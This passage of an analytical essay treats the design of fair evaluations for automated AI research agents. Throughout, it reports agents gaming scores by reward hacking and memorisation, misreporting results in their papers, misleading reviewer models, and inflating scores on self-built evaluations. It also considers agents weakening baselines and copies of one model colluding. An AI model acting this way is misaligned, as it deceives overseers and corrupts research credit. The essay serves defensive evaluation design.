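Parts of this are already common practice. In the August AAR study, Chen and colleagues measured the untrained models' scores themselves, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the idea to stronger baselines. Each task starts from a human-verified reproduction of a published baseline. A separate agent then computes every score on held-out data, using the benchmark's standard evaluation code and none of the research agent's code. The study also includes a baseline that only tunes settings, which would reveal whether a published baseline had been poorly tuned.

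A frozen baseline score isn't enough for kernel tasks, because running times depend on the machine. The baseline has to run again under the same conditions as each submission, so the evaluator has to protect those conditions too. For other tasks, the evaluator should keep each baseline's code and trained weights along with its score, in case the test or the scoring program changes.

Freezing the baselines doesn't protect against neglect by the evaluator. If the evaluator tunes DPO badly, every agent gets too much credit until someone notices. A matched tuning budget reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will use it well.

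### Separating the agent's feedback from its grade

Even when the baselines are frozen, an agent can inflate its margin over them by exploiting the score that guides its search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a September 2026 study from the company Weco AI, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues kept that score separate from the grade they used to decide which agents survived.

One system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for AI development tasks, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's programs do better than those of the best earlier version on private data that the agent never receives. The earlier version's grade is already on record and every version gets the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't win by making its predecessor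 worse or by using a larger budget.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which had not been used to select the agents. Each agent optimized kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers put the optimized kernels into training runs for three kinds of model. They adapted this comparison of public and private results from *SpecBench* (2026). A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster than the reference in isolation but crashed in the training run or kept less than half its speedup.

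| Agent | Reward hacking, out of 38 pairs of kernel and training run |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent in the first half of the run | 39% |
| Final agent | 32% |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 39% |

The drop from 55% to 32% is about nine pairs and is probably real. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is only about three pairs and could easily be chance.

It isn't clear how much of the drop came from separating the two scores. The researchers didn't run a version of the outer loop that selected agents by their public scores, and they couldn't tell which rewrites reduced reward hacking. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that the score will be based on hidden data, which may explain some of the change. The measure also counts kernels that don't work well in training for reasons other than reward hacking. And it doesn't test whether agents would weaken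 a baseline, since the agents had no reference to run themselves.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, has more direct evidence that a separate grade is useful. It uses different secret seeds to generate the test inputs for the scores agents see and for the final grade. When the researchers relaxed the protocol and kept the inputs fixed, one Qwen model's program appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the reference because it had stored an earlier answer. On new inputs, it ran 20 times as fast. This is a single case, but credit based on the fixed inputs would have greatly overstated the speedup.

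### When the agent has to run a comparator

Sometimes the agent is the obvious choice to run a baseline. It may already have the code for a plain version of its own method, or it may think of a simple competing method that isn't in the suite.

One safeguard is to let the agent's run raise the reference but never lower it. The last column of the earlier table shows that once the evaluator's own DPO score counts, the agent gains nothing from a worse run. But the rule also gives the agent no reason to run DPO well, because if it ran DPO honestly and scored 0.76, it would lose all its credit.

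Repeated runs can also raise the reference by luck, so the evaluator should rescore any better configuration on fresh questions before raising it.

A second safeguard is to void the comparison if the agent's result for a comparator falls outside the range the evaluator expects. This catches only large discrepancies. If the evaluator and the agent each measure DPO with an independent standard error of 0.02, their results should differ by less than 0.055 about 95% of the time. An agent that reported 0.68 instead of 0.73 would therefore pass the check. If the evaluator used that figure as the reference, the agent's credit would triple. The evaluator should always use its own score as the reference and treat the agent's result only as a warning sign.

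The check also raises false alarms. With six comparators and a 95% range for each, about 26% of honest agents would have at least one result outside its range. A 99% range would reduce this to 6%, but would allow discrepancies of up to 0.073. So an unusual result should lead to a rerun or an inspection before any penalty. *HPCAgent-Bench* sends suspicious results to a person, and did so for only 54 of 10,633 submissions.

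The evaluator can also require the agent to register each baseline's configuration before any results exist. Otherwise the agent could run DPO five times and report the worst run. With a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the worst of five would score about 0.023 below the average, enough to roughly double the agent's credit from 0.07 to 0.15. The registration would specify the data, the settings to try, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

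The August study already registers the agents' own methods, through short papers that agents finalize before training. Each approval covers one exact version of the code, so any edit requires a new approval. The same system could cover comparators. But an agent can still register a weak configuration, so registration limits selective reporting but doesn't ensure that the settings are fair.

Someone also has to check that the agent did what it registered. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' papers with the files from their experiments and found that the reported results didn't match the files in 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code. In the August study, agents tried to mislead the model reviewing their proposals in eight of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating. The evaluator should therefore check the code and logs as well as the agent's description. Luo and colleagues'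 auditor was more accurate when it had the code and logs.

### Paying for better baselines

None of these safeguards gives anyone a reason to improve the baselines. The evaluator could create one by rewarding a separate party, either a person or a second agent, for raising the reference score. In the running example, raising DPO's score from 0.73 to 0.74 would cut the research agent's credit from 0.07 to 0.04 and earn the second agent a reward.

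This is the only defence that directly counters neglect. It is also affordable, since running one extra agent for 48 hours at the August study's rate of $4 an hour would cost $192, plus the cost of training the comparators. No published study seems to have tried it with automated alignment researchers.

The second agent could inflate a comparator's score with the same shortcuts that research agents use, so it should face the same monitor, capability gate and fresh test questions. It should also use only simple, established methods, because otherwise it would be doing new research instead of producing baselines. And it shouldn't have access to the research agent's unpublished work. If it copied the new idea into a comparator, the research agent would lose credit for its own discovery.

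### Evaluator errors, new tasks and shared blind spots

An evaluator can weaken a baseline by accident, and agents have little reason to report it. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, a faulty scoring program crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed. The final agent fixed this with a small patch. The researchers note that the agent repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it, but the fault was lowering the agent's score, so the repair was also in its interest. An agent that found a bug lowering the DPO baseline's score would lose credit by reporting it. A reward for confirmed bug reports would remove that conflict if it were larger than the credit the agent would lose.

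Any such repair also makes old scores out of date. A version of the agent graded before the repair could have lost marks that a later version kept, so part of the apparent improvement would come from the repair. The evaluator therefore has to rescore the comparators whenever the scoring program changes.

New tasks are harder to protect because they have no frozen scores. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because weaker models showed them too rarely. If an agent designs a test for such a failure, it controls the measurement as well as the method. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, agents had to build an evaluation for a model, and the visible scorer accepted whatever score the evaluation reported. When the researchers allowed cheating, twelve models reported about 0.85 for a model that scored 0.46 on held-out data.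 The evaluator should withhold credit on a new test until it has checked the test and run its own comparators on it.

Using the same model in several roles creates another weakness. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved the researcher's code. If the same model also tuned the baselines, it might overlook the same technique in each role. For example, it might never try prompting without the chat template, and the baseline's low score would look like an honest result.

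Switching to a different reviewer model may not help much. Huang and colleagues had a panel of three models review submissions from agents instructed to cheat without the panel noticing. A second panel, with models from three other developers, also passed 44 of the 56 cheating submissions that the first had passed. Huang and colleagues suggest that reviewers with the same evidence tend to miss the same things, and recommend tests that don't rely on evidence from the agent. For baselines, this means rerunning a comparator instead of asking more models to read its description. The evaluator can also compare the scores from its rerun with published results for the same method and model, since a large shortfall would suggest that the rerun was poor.

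The agent improving the baselines and the research agent might also collude, especially if they are copies of one model. Both could earn more reward over several versions of the suite by taking turns making small improvements, just as a single agent can gain by revealing its progress in stages. Rewarding each agent only for its final result against a fixed reference would remove most of that incentive, but it wouldn't stop copies that favour each other for some other reason. A person should therefore tune at least a few of the baselines independently and check whether the agent's versions score as well.
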